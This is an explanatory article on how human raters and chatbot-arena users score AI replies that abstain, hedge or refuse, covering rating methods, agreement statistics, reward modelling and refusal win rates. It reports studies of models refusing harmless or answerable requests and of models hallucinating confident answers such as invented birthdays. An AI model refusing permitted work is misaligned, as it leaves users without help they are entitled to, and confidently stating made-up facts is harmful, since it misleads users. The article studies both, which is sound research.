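# How raters score AI answers that decline, hedge or refuse

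## What does it mean for an AI to decline, and how is that scored?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then reply to a user's request, or prompt. A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers then use post-training to shape how it replies to people. Much of post-training relies on judgements of quality, typically made by a paid worker who reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some replies do not give users what they asked for, because the model lacks the information, the question has no answer, or the developer does not want the model to help. Training makes highly rated kinds of reply more common, so how people rate these replies affects how often an assistant will say that it does not know something.

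Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple test case. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts in May 2025 it produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination. A model that cannot answer the question reliably could produce any of these replies (the wordings are invented):

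| Reply | Possible wording | What the user has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Confident guess | "30 September." | A date, very probably wrong |
| Hedged guess | "I think it's 30 September, but I'm not certain." | The same date, with a reason to check it |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | No date, and a reason to look elsewhere |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the computer scientist?" | No date yet |
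| Safety refusal | "I can't share personal details about individuals." | No date, and no idea whether the model had one |

### Kinds of declining

In the widest sense, declining means withholding all or part of what the user asked for, for any reason. An abstention, such as "I don't know", is a reply that declines because the model lacks the answer or because nobody could answer the question as put. A clarifying question usually belongs here too, since it withholds the answer until the user supplies what is missing. A technical refusal cites a lack of information, access or ability, so the term covers abstentions and some other replies. For example, a text-only assistant that turns down a request for a drawing has made a technical refusal, even though uncertainty plays no part in it. A safety refusal, which some studies call an ethical refusal, cites ethics, law or safety.

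Other replies fall between answering and declining. A hedge is wording, such as "I think" or "possibly", that expresses doubt about an answer the model still gives. With a disclaimer, the model states a limit or concern and then attempts the task. In partial compliance, the model gives general information on the topic but leaves out the specific content requested, without openly refusing. For the birthday question, an example would be "Sometime in autumn", which is true but less specific than the user wanted.

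Reasons for declining can overlap. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted refusals from public training datasets into sixteen categories under two headings, things a model cannot do and things it should not do. They gave up on making the categories exclusive. A text-only model asked for a graphic image, for example, has grounds for declining under both headings. Many of the refusals gave no reason, so the annotator had to infer one from the request.

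Researchers do not agree on what "abstention" means either. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines it as any refusal to answer, including a refusal because of potential harm. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models hold back on unanswerable questions, excludes safety refusals but counts caveats and partial answers. Two studies that report an "abstention rate" may therefore have counted quite different replies. Excluding safety refusals is more useful for studying whether raters punish ignorance, because it separates not knowing an answer from being unwilling to give one.

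A reply can also announce a refusal and then supply the content, or announce compliance and then withhold it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both cases in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They code compliance by what the reply delivers, and treat apologies and softening phrases as separate features that may or may not accompany a refusal.

### Helpful in which sense?

Raters are often instructed to judge which reply is more helpful, but "helpful" can mean at least three things. An example from Kirichenko and colleagues shows how these meanings can differ. A user writes that a vet has prescribed prednisone for a dog at 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't state its weight.

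"Give her 50 mg" gives the user the dose they asked for, and is right if the dog weighs 10 kg. "Multiply her weight in kilograms by five" gives no figure but lets the user work out the dose. "How much does she weigh?" protects the user from error but requires another exchange. Raters can disagree about which answer is most helpful without misreading the word. A rater who takes helpfulness to mean finishing the job may well prefer the 50 mg, while one who pictures a 30 kg dog, whose dose would be 150 mg, will not.

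Raters made this choice themselves for some influential training data. Von Recum and colleagues point out that when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained an early assistant in 2022, it asked annotators to choose the more helpful and less harmful reply at each turn, which let them define "helpful" and "harmful" implicitly.

### Collecting a rating

Raters either choose between two replies to the same prompt (pairwise rating) or score each reply on its own (pointwise rating). *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers one dataset of each type. In MultiPref, four annotators judge each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. Each annotator marks one reply as slightly or significantly better, or calls a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtract one reply's score from the other's to get a preference,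 which counts as slight if the scores differ by one point and significant if they differ by two or more.

A five-point comparison scale lets raters mark a tie, but a scale with an even number of points has no middle position, so a rater who finds two replies equally good must still favor one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on this kind of training, describes early work that used an eight-point scale and then reduced every rating to a binary label before training. The result is a preference pair, which consists of two replies to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

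Lambert stresses that the label "chosen" means a reply was better than the other one shown, and that it may still be wrong. If both replies to the birthday question give wrong dates, one of them is still labeled "chosen". "I don't know" can be chosen only if a model produced it as one of the replies being compared.

Several people often rate the same pair of answers, and developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, so a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote produce the same label. Developers also drop some pairs entirely. The original release of HelpSteer2, for example, left out items with high disagreement. This matters for declining because refusals are among the things annotators disagree about.

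Researchers measure such disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw rate of agreement between two raters for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which the raters agree, and Pe is the share expected if each rater used each label equally often as before but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean less than chance.

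Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference when one label is rare. Suppose two people sort 100 replies into refusals and non-refusals and agree on 80. If each labels half the replies refusals, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. If each labels only ten replies refusals, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is about −0.1. In the second case, they never label the same reply a refusal, despite agreeing on 80% of replies. For ordered scales such as 1 to 5, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two scores, so 1 against 5 counts 16 times as much as 3 against 4.

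### From ratings to training

A developer cannot ask a person to rate every reply a model produces during training. The usual solution is a reward model: a second model that learns from the collected ratings to predict how well people will like a reply, and expresses the prediction as a single number. With pointwise data, it can simply learn to predict the annotators' scores. With pairwise data, the standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores:

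P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards for replies A and B. The probability depends only on the gap between them. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 1 gives 0.73, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 6 and 5. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose 100 raters compare two replies, the invented date "30 September" and "I don't know". 27 raters look the date up, find it wrong and choose "I don't know", while the other 73 trust the date and choose it. The rewards that best fit these votes are about 1 point higher for the false date than for "I don't know". If 60 raters had checked, only 40 would have chosen the false date, and its best-fitting reward would be about 0.4 points lower than the reward for "I don't know". The replies are the same in both cases, so the reward for admitting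 ignorance depends on how many raters can, and do, catch the error.

Majority labels make the gap bigger. If three of four raters choose A and the developer trains on all four votes, the best fit is a probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the target probability becomes 1, which no finite gap can produce. In practice, other examples in the data still limit the gap, but the dissenting vote for "I don't know" no longer does.

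The assistant then writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In both methods, the truth of a reply affects training only through the raters' choices. The reward is a single number that has to represent several qualities. *Lecture 8*, a set of slides on preference data, lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among them. A low reward for "I don't know" doesn't show which of these the raters found lacking.

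### Human labels among other signals in 2026

Human preferences are now one of several training signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes RLHF alongside two other kinds of reinforcement learning. One uses automatic checks to set rewards, mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare the output with a known solution. The other uses rubrics, which are written criteria for a good reply. An AI judge (a language model used in place of a human rater) assesses each criterion, and the training software combines the results into one reward. Developers also use AI judges to produce preference labels directly, often as a cheaper substitute for human labels.

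Developers still use human comparisons. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic states that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where no program can check the answer. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Findings about how people rate declining therefore apply to part of the training signal, but outsiders cannot measure how large that part is.

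The other signals don't determine how to score an answer that declines, either. A checker that has Kalai's real birthday would mark "30 September" wrong, but under plain right-or-wrong scoring it would also give "I don't know" no credit. Under a rubric, an answer earns credit for admitting ignorance only if someone included that as a criterion.

### Deciding whether a reply declined at all

Before anyone can measure how raters treat declining, someone has to label which replies decline, and careful readers differ on this. To test their automatic scoring, Kirichenko and colleagues drew 300 replies from Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, choosing a mix of apparent abstentions and apparent answers. Three of the researchers independently labelled each reply as a full abstention, a partial abstention or no abstention. When they disagreed, they reviewed the case together and agreed on a label. Some of the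 benchmark's "ground truth" labels were therefore settled by discussion among the people who wrote the definition of abstention.

The instructions to the AI judge show why it is hard to decide what counts as an abstention. One sample question is whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. The answer "Leopards don't have wings" counts as an abstention because it rejects the question's premise, though many readers would call it a good, direct answer. An approximate answer with a note about the model's knowledge cut-off also counts as an abstention, though a stricter scheme would record it as an answer with a disclaimer.

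The number of abstentions reported also depends on which AI model is the judge. Measured against the human labels, the small Llama 3.1 8B and the larger GPT-4o were almost equally accurate, at 88% and 89%. But the small model found 83% of the abstentions and was right in 86% of the cases it flagged, while GPT-4o found 77% and was right in 96%. By these figures, GPT-4o would report about a fifth fewer abstentions than the human labellers did, and the small model only a few per cent fewer. In *RAW*, a study of how users react to refusals in chat logs, Kireyev (2026) reports that two AI judges agreed on 89% of refusal labels. That figure doesn't correct for chance agreement. Kappa, which does, would be 0.78 if each judge had flagged half the replies and 0.39 if each had flagged a tenth.

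Agreement on the reason for a refusal can be even lower. Von Recum and colleagues had four annotators sort 501 refusals into categories, and all four agreed on a single category in 27% of cases, though the sample was chosen to include unusual and difficult items. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 1.0 between two coders, both for whether a reply complied and for the reason it gave. Those coders were two of the paper's authors, who had revised the codebook over three rounds of practice and used it on 100 replies to plainly harmful requests, where most refusals are explicit. High agreement therefore seems achievable with few categories, practised coders and clear cases. The birthday and dog's prednisone examples are less clear, and ordinary raters don't get practice rounds with the researchers.

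How declining is labelled affects the refusal penalty, which is the fall in a reply's win rate or score associated with declining. This is the quantity that researchers studying rater behaviour most want to know. The penalty will look small if the labels count well-liked corrections, such as the one about leopards, as declining, but the same ratings can produce a large penalty if the labels count only flat refusals.

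## How often do raters disagree about refusals, and over what?

A refusal penalty is an average over raters, so it can hide disagreement. If half the raters strongly prefer a refusal and half strongly prefer the reply that complied, the penalty is zero, just as it would be if no rater had a preference. Telling these cases apart requires separate votes from several raters on each pair, which public preference datasets had mostly lacked. Zhang and colleagues worked with the creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to release the individual votes behind those datasets, and studied the pairs on which raters disagreed.

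### How often raters split

Zhang and colleagues call a preference diverging when raters disagree about which reply is better and at least one of them has a strong preference. For example, a preference is diverging if three raters call reply A significantly better and the fourth calls reply B slightly better, but not if two raters call A slightly better and the other two call B slightly better.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
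|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Who rated | 189 people, hired through Prolific | about 1,000 people in the US, hired through Scale AI |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Both kappas are closer to chance than to perfect agreement. In 74 of a test sample of 500 MultiPref pairs, at least one rater strongly preferred one reply while another strongly preferred the other. The equivalent figure for HelpSteer2 was 69 of 576. In the same MultiPref sample, 178 pairs diverged, more than the 127 that had a winner no rater voted against.

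The two datasets use different rating formats and prompts, so the gap between 39% and 24% doesn't show that MultiPref's raters were more prone to disagree.

A figure like 39% could come from rater error or from real differences in preference. Leaving aside ties and strength of preference, if four raters all truly prefer the same reply but each picks the wrong one 12% of the time, they would split on about 40% of pairs. Raters who never made mistakes would split on about 39% of pairs if a quarter of people truly preferred the other reply on 57% of pairs and everyone agreed on the rest. A majority vote usually recovers the shared preference in the first case, but discards the preference of a real minority in the second.

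### What the disagreements are about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly selected diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes for the disagreement. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could give a pair more than one cause. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, so the researchers often differed on why raters had disagreed about a pair.

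| Cause of disagreement | Share of diverging pairs, MultiPref | Share of diverging pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one reply complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
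| Refusal: both replies refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues don't state whether these percentages are based on the 100 pairs or the 50. Nineteen of the twenty figures are even numbers, as they would be with 50 pairs, where each pair counts for two percentage points. The exception is the 5% for comply-versus-refuse in MultiPref, which 50 pairs can't produce. A 4% in this table therefore most likely means two pairs, and at most four. If it means two out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. The zeros are also weak evidence, because a cause behind 7% of all diverging pairs could still be absent from a sample of 50.

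The four refusal rows sort disagreements in two ways. Two rows give the reason for refusing (safety or capabilities), and the other two show whether one response refused or both did. In HelpSteer2, nobody found a safety refusal or a pair in which both responses refused, so the 4% for capabilities and the 4% for comply-versus-refuse are probably the same few pairs. In MultiPref, the two reasons add up to 20% and the other two rows to 25%, but the table doesn't show how many of the comply-versus-refuse disagreements concerned safety and how many concerned ability.

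These disagreements are a small share of all pairs. Comply-versus-refuse splits would make up about 2% of MultiPref (5% of 39%) and 1% of HelpSteer2, and splits between two refusals would make up about 8% of MultiPref. Much of the difference between the datasets probably comes from their prompts, since MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, which was built around harmful requests.

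These figures don't show how often raters disagree when they see a refusal, because that depends on how many pairs contained one. If 3% of MultiPref pairs set a refusal against a reply that complied, a 2% share of splits would mean that raters divided on two-thirds of those pairs. If 10% did, raters divided on only a fifth. The table supports only the narrower conclusion that most disagreement between raters is about something other than refusing.

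### What each side could be valuing

In one comply-versus-refuse pair, the user asks what concepts the assistant would put into a video game about overthrowing the US government. One reply apologises and refuses, while the other calls the question fascinating and starts discussing politics, sociology and psychology. A rater who prefers the second reply can point out that this is fiction, that many games have such plots, and that game design ideas would be little help in a real insurrection. A rater who prefers the refusal may suspect that the game is a pretext, or may accept that this user is harmless but still want an assistant with millions of users to keep away from political violence. Evidence about what users do with such answers could settle whether the suspicion is justified, but not whether an assistant should avoid the subject altogether.

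The example for safety is a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply states that physical discipline isn't acceptable, which protects the animal and is what many people would consider the correct answer. The other begins to list acceptable ways, as the owner asked, and a rater who takes "physical" to include lifting a dog off the sofa may see no cruelty in it.

The capabilities example is the closest to an admission of ignorance. The user types "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??" and one reply says it isn't possible to evaluate the expression, while the other offers a possible interpretation. Most people can read this as 3 × 9 − 7, which is 20, so a rater has good reason to reward the attempt. There is less reason to prefer the other reply, though a rater might take the odd spelling as a sign that the user meant something else, and prefer no answer to an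 answer to the wrong question. Since the prompt contained the information needed, a rater who marks this reply down is penalizing a model for declining a question it could have answered. The same rater might treat "I don't know" quite differently when the model really lacks the answer.

The example of two refusals is a pair of replies to a user who asks why Latinos are privileged. One says that Latinos, like all people, have the capacity for both privilege and oppression. The other apologises, corrects the assumption and says that Latinos are not privileged. Raters who want a false premise corrected plainly will prefer the second, and raters who dislike being told off may prefer the first. Both replies challenge the question, as "Leopards don't have wings" does, so they aren't refusals in the everyday sense, and a stricter definition would count them as answers. If many pairs in this row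 are similar, its 20% partly reflects how the replies were labelled.

Some disagreements about declining may also be counted under other rows. The example for length is a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other, at 53 words, opens by saying it depends on personal preference. A rater could reject the second reply because it is short or because it doesn't choose a metal.

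The example for errors has a different problem, which is that raters could not choose a reply that admitted doubt. A user asks whether there is an efficient algorithm for finding a generator of a certain mathematical group, and both replies say yes. One names Pollard's rho, which factors integers, and the other names the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither algorithm finds a generator by itself, so the raters were disagreeing over two confident mistakes.

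### Values, readings or answers made up on the spot

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, because factors such as length, technical level and the interpretation of an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of cases. But they inferred those causes from the pairs of replies, and a visible difference between two replies doesn't prove that a rater has a stable preference about it and would choose the same way a week later.

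*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* separates three sources of disagreement over safety: raters who misunderstand the task or make mistakes, ambiguous instructions, and raters who hold different values. Each calls for a different remedy, such as quality control for the first and clearer wording for the second. Asking raters to explain their ratings is an expensive way to identify the source, and it can mislead because their stated reasons often don't match how they decided.

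Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the more basic doubt that raters may have no preference until somebody asks for one. They draw on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Later work suggested that people answer questions they have no opinion on to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know".

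Repeating questions and defining "helpful" can help distinguish these explanations. Raters who differ in values should repeat their own verdicts when they see the same pair again, and should still disagree after they read a definition of "helpful". Raters who read "helpful" differently should also repeat themselves, but a definition should bring them closer together. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three raters, one who takes the word to mean informative, one emotionally supportive and one actionable. Each could be consistent, so repeated questions won't expose the misunderstanding. Raters who make up an answer on the spot should contradict themselves when asked again.

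Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, in which one person had scored the same reply, from the same model and to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on separate occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference, mostly because the exchange was a greeting or something equally bland. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind.

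In two of those 14, the chatbot came close to declining. Asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, it gave a neutral reply, which one rater scored 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. In a conversation about slavery and racism, a user asked whether the chatbot wanted to change the topic, and it agreed that this would be best. One rater scored that reply 90 one time and 59 another. Each reply could fairly be called "balanced" or "tactful", but also "evasive", and the same person may see it differently at different times. Two raters who disagree about an evasive reply may therefore differ less in their values than in what they happened to notice.

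It is unclear how common this is. Ghafouri and colleagues picked the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so those cases can't be used to estimate a rate. They also report that 136 of 683 near-duplicate items (20%) received scores at least 15 points apart, but only 65 of those involved the same prompt and the same reply. In the other 71, the prompt or reply differed, so the rater may have had good reason to change the score.

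A second test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people score prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. The wording usually made little difference. In 71% of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version about suppressing automatic shutdown.

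### Does removing inconsistent raters change the labels?

It can. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To get there, they sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and gave each rater an inconsistency ratio for each theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

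A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means theme makes no difference to how widely the scores spread. The researchers then simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and counting it as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, flipped the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11.

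The second count shows that shifting the rater pool in either direction changes some labels. A random half of the raters would be a useful comparison, since with only five votes per prompt, some close results will flip by chance.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Suppose the privacy theme includes a question about where a chief executive went to college and a request for schoolchildren's personal records. A rater who sensibly scores them 5 and 80 will have a higher ratio than one who scores both 70, because the first rater's scores vary more within the theme. This could help explain why raters with low ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read the gap as a sign that unstable raters are more permissive, but some of the raters they class as unstable may be better at recognising harmless prompts.

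PluriHarms raters judged requests without seeing any replies. If the result applies to replies at all, it applies to safety refusals, because someone who finds a request harmful is more likely to want it refused. It offers no evidence on whether raters' scores for "I don't know" are stable.

### Raters' backgrounds

If differences in values drive disagreement, a rater's background might help predict their scores, and *PluriHarms* finds some support for this in judgements of harm. Education, gender and political affiliation were among the strong predictors of how harmful a person found a prompt, while a statistical selection procedure left out race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion. Some traits also interacted. For example, political differences were larger among people with experience of toxic behaviour online. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*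 also reports that demographic groups differ in their safety priorities.

Raters' backgrounds were much less useful for predicting who would be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues tested age, gender, education, income, politics and several psychological measures among the PluriHarms raters, and found that together they explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. The estimated difference for women was 0.04, against a typical ratio of about 0.87, and wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level. A developer therefore couldn't use demographics to screen out inconsistent raters.

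Other value judgements show no clear demographic pattern. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people per scenario chose the preferable of two actions, or marked neither as better. Across about 23,000 judgements, raters in every recorded demographic group favoured the action that displayed a given trait at similar rates. The researchers still recommend a larger sample from more cultures and countries.

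None of these results apply directly to refusals, because two people can agree that a request is harmful and still disagree about a refusal if one finds it curt or wanted a safer alternative. The effect of a rater's country is even harder to study with the data behind the refusal percentages, because all of HelpSteer2's raters were in the United States and MultiPref required fluent English.

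## What do users choose when one of two chatbots declines?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, judge replies to their own prompts, unlike the paid raters for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's account of its own design, explains that a visitor types any prompt and two anonymous models reply side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before voting for the model that seems better or choosing "tie" or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence the choice.

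Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied refusals by starting with 57,477 of these comparisons and keeping the 49,938 in which the visitor had sent a single prompt. The comparisons probably come from a dataset of similar size, "over 55,000" conversations, that LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, released on 2 May 2024. If so, the votes were cast between April 2023, when Arena began collecting them, and the start of May 2024. They compare answers from models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2.

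### Finding the refusals

Pasch searched the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", found about 6,700 pairs, and labelled both replies in 1,750 of them by hand. The 3,500 replies fell into five categories: normal answers, technical refusals, safety refusals (which Pasch calls ethical), technical disclaimers and safety disclaimers. A reply that declined and then offered a legal alternative still counted as a refusal, and one that cited both ethics and inability counted as a safety refusal.

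One person assigned the labels. GPT-4-turbo, using the same categories, agreed with them at a kappa of 0.67. When Pasch checked 50 of the disagreements, the human label seemed right in 49.

Pasch then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to apply the labels to the whole dataset. On labelled replies held back for testing, it chose the right category 88% of the time. But the test sample had a higher share of refusals and disclaimers than the full dataset. Normal answers made up about 41% of the test sample and 87% of the full dataset, so mistaking them for refusals matters more in the full dataset. If the model mislabelled 1% of normal answers there as technical refusals, those roughly 870 mistakes would make up over a quarter of the technical refusals it reported. Normal answers win far more often, so removing the mislabelled ones would cut the technical refusals' win rate from 16% to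 about 9%, and the real penalty would be larger than the reported one.

### How often refusals win

| Type of reply | Number | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against normal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Safety disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
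| Safety refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

A normal answer wins only 36% of the time because so many votes are ties. Technical refusals win less than half as often as normal answers, and safety refusals win less than a quarter as often. There are thousands of refusals of each kind, so chance could change these rates by only about a percentage point.

The last column is lower because refusals do better against other refusals. The effect is largest for safety disclaimers, which win 27% of the time against normal answers but 38% overall, slightly more than normal answers do. Some of their other wins came against models that had refused outright, so the overall rate is weak evidence that users like a warning before the answer.

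Ties are harder to interpret. Pasch reports three outcomes although the site has four buttons, so the ties presumably include votes for "both are bad". A tie involving a refusal could therefore mean that the visitor thought the refusal was as good as the answer, or that both were bad. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, counted ties and "both are bad" votes separately for English-language votes from the summer of 2024, and each made up about 19%.

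### The penalty as a reward gap

Under the Bradley–Terry model, and leaving out ties, the reward gap between two replies is the natural logarithm of one reply's wins divided by its losses:

rA − rB = ln(A's wins / A's losses)

In Pasch's results, technical refusals won 26% of the votes that picked a winner, and safety refusals won 14%. Their win/loss ratios were 0.35 and 0.16, which correspond to gaps of about −1.05 and −1.83. Technical disclaimers had a ratio of 0.77, for a gap of only −0.26. The 26% for technical refusals happens to be close to the 27% that "I don't know" won in the invented birthday vote.

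These gaps are averages over all the opponents that refusals faced, including other refusals, and they exclude the roughly 40% of votes that were ties. The gaps are larger against normal answers alone. If the tie rates stayed at 39% and 41%, win rates of 13% and 4% would correspond to gaps of about −1.3 and −2.6. Ties are probably rarer when only one model refuses, which would make the gaps even larger.

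The conversion also assumes that a reply has one fixed reward, regardless of which reply it is compared with. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests the axiom behind this assumption on about 1.8 million Arena votes and reports that the axiom fails for similar models. Two refusals of the same prompt are often nearly identical, so the formula may fit them poorly. The gaps are therefore best treated as approximate.

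### Do weaker models explain it?

Weaker models may refuse more often. A weak model that refused might well have lost even if it had answered, so comparing its refusals with the 36% average would exaggerate the penalty for refusing.

Pasch uses regressions to estimate the effect of refusing, controlling for which model wrote the reply, the reply's length and similarity to the prompt, and the same features of the opposing reply, including whether it refused. A technical refusal lowers the win rate by an estimated 21 percentage points, close to the raw difference of 20. A safety refusal lowers it by an estimated 37.5 points, compared with a raw difference of 28. The estimated reductions for disclaimers are 10 points if technical and 7 if about safety. Differences in the models' average strength therefore don't explain the lower win rates.

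The rise for safety refusals probably comes from controlling for opponents. A prompt that makes one model refuse often makes the other refuse too, so a model that refuses passes up a normal answer that would win far more than 36% of the time.

The regressions can't compare a refusal with the answer the same model would otherwise have given to that prompt. A model is most likely to say it lacks information when it does, and it might otherwise have made up an answer. The control for the model reflects only how good its answers usually are. If a visitor would have spotted the made-up answer, the model lost less than the estimated 21 points by declining.

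### Phrasing and sensitive requests

Longer safety refusals won more often, with each increase of one standard deviation in length associated with a win rate 9 points higher. Pasch also measured similarity to the prompt, as a sign that the reply engaged with the request. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with a win rate 1.6 points higher for safety refusals and 2.5 points higher for technical refusals. Length had no clear effect for technical refusals. Perhaps a longer safety refusal may include reasons or a useful alternative, while a person who wants today's gold price gains little from a longer explanation of why the model can't look it up.

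The length of a refusal might also reflect the kind of request that produced it. Controlled experiments that vary the wording, such as *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), are better suited to separating the effect of length from that of the request.

Pasch also ran the prompts that had drawn safety refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. It flagged only 30% of them, and the rest included prompts about lighthearted jokes and cheating in video games. Safety refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones, with win/loss ratios of 0.28 and 0.13. Those ratios correspond to reward gaps of about −1.3 and −2.0. Even on flagged prompts, safety refusals did worse than the average technical refusal.

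Pasch concludes that users penalise refusals less when the request is clearly harmful. That may be right, but these rates don't control for what the other model did, and two models are more likely to both refuse a request when it is plainly harmful. More of these double refusals would bring the win/loss ratio closer to 1 even if users penalised all refusals equally. The tie rate was indeed higher on flagged prompts, at 45% against 38%.

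The evidence on particular subjects is weaker still. The highest win rate, 17% for hate, comes from about seven wins in 41 replies. Sexual content and violence have identical win, loss and tie rates, although one category has 42 replies and the other 234. The match may be a copying error.

### What a vote leaves out

Pasch's data record which reply a visitor preferred, but nobody checked whether the winning answers were true. Some technical refusals may have lost to correct answers, which visitors were right to prefer, and others to hallucinated ones. The 13% win rate combines the two cases in unknown proportions.

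Users can prefer a hallucination to a refusal. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations and least satisfied with refusals. This ordering held in every version of the experiment that included refusals.

"Technical refusal" is also a broader category than abstention. Pasch's example is a model that can't give the current gold price because it has no access to real-time data. Other replies in the category may simply admit ignorance, but Pasch gives no separate win rate for them. Users might be more forgiving when a model lacks real-time data than when it doesn't know a fact, or they might like the directness of "I don't know." The 16% win rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often users choose an abstention.

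The people voting may be unusual too. Caoui describes Arena users as a specialised group that includes researchers, engineers and early adopters, who may notice differences that most people would miss. They also have less at stake when they compare chatbots out of interest than someone who is about to sell a gold ring and needs to know whether the price is real.

### Votes on newer models

Later work confirms that Arena users dislike refusals, though it doesn't update Pasch's win rates. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examines what people reward in seven preference datasets without choosing the features in advance. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal representation of a text into features that people can interpret. The paper reports that LMArena users tend to vote against refusals. This is useful support for Pasch's finding because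 Pasch looked for a refusal penalty from the start, while Movva and colleagues found one without looking for it specifically.

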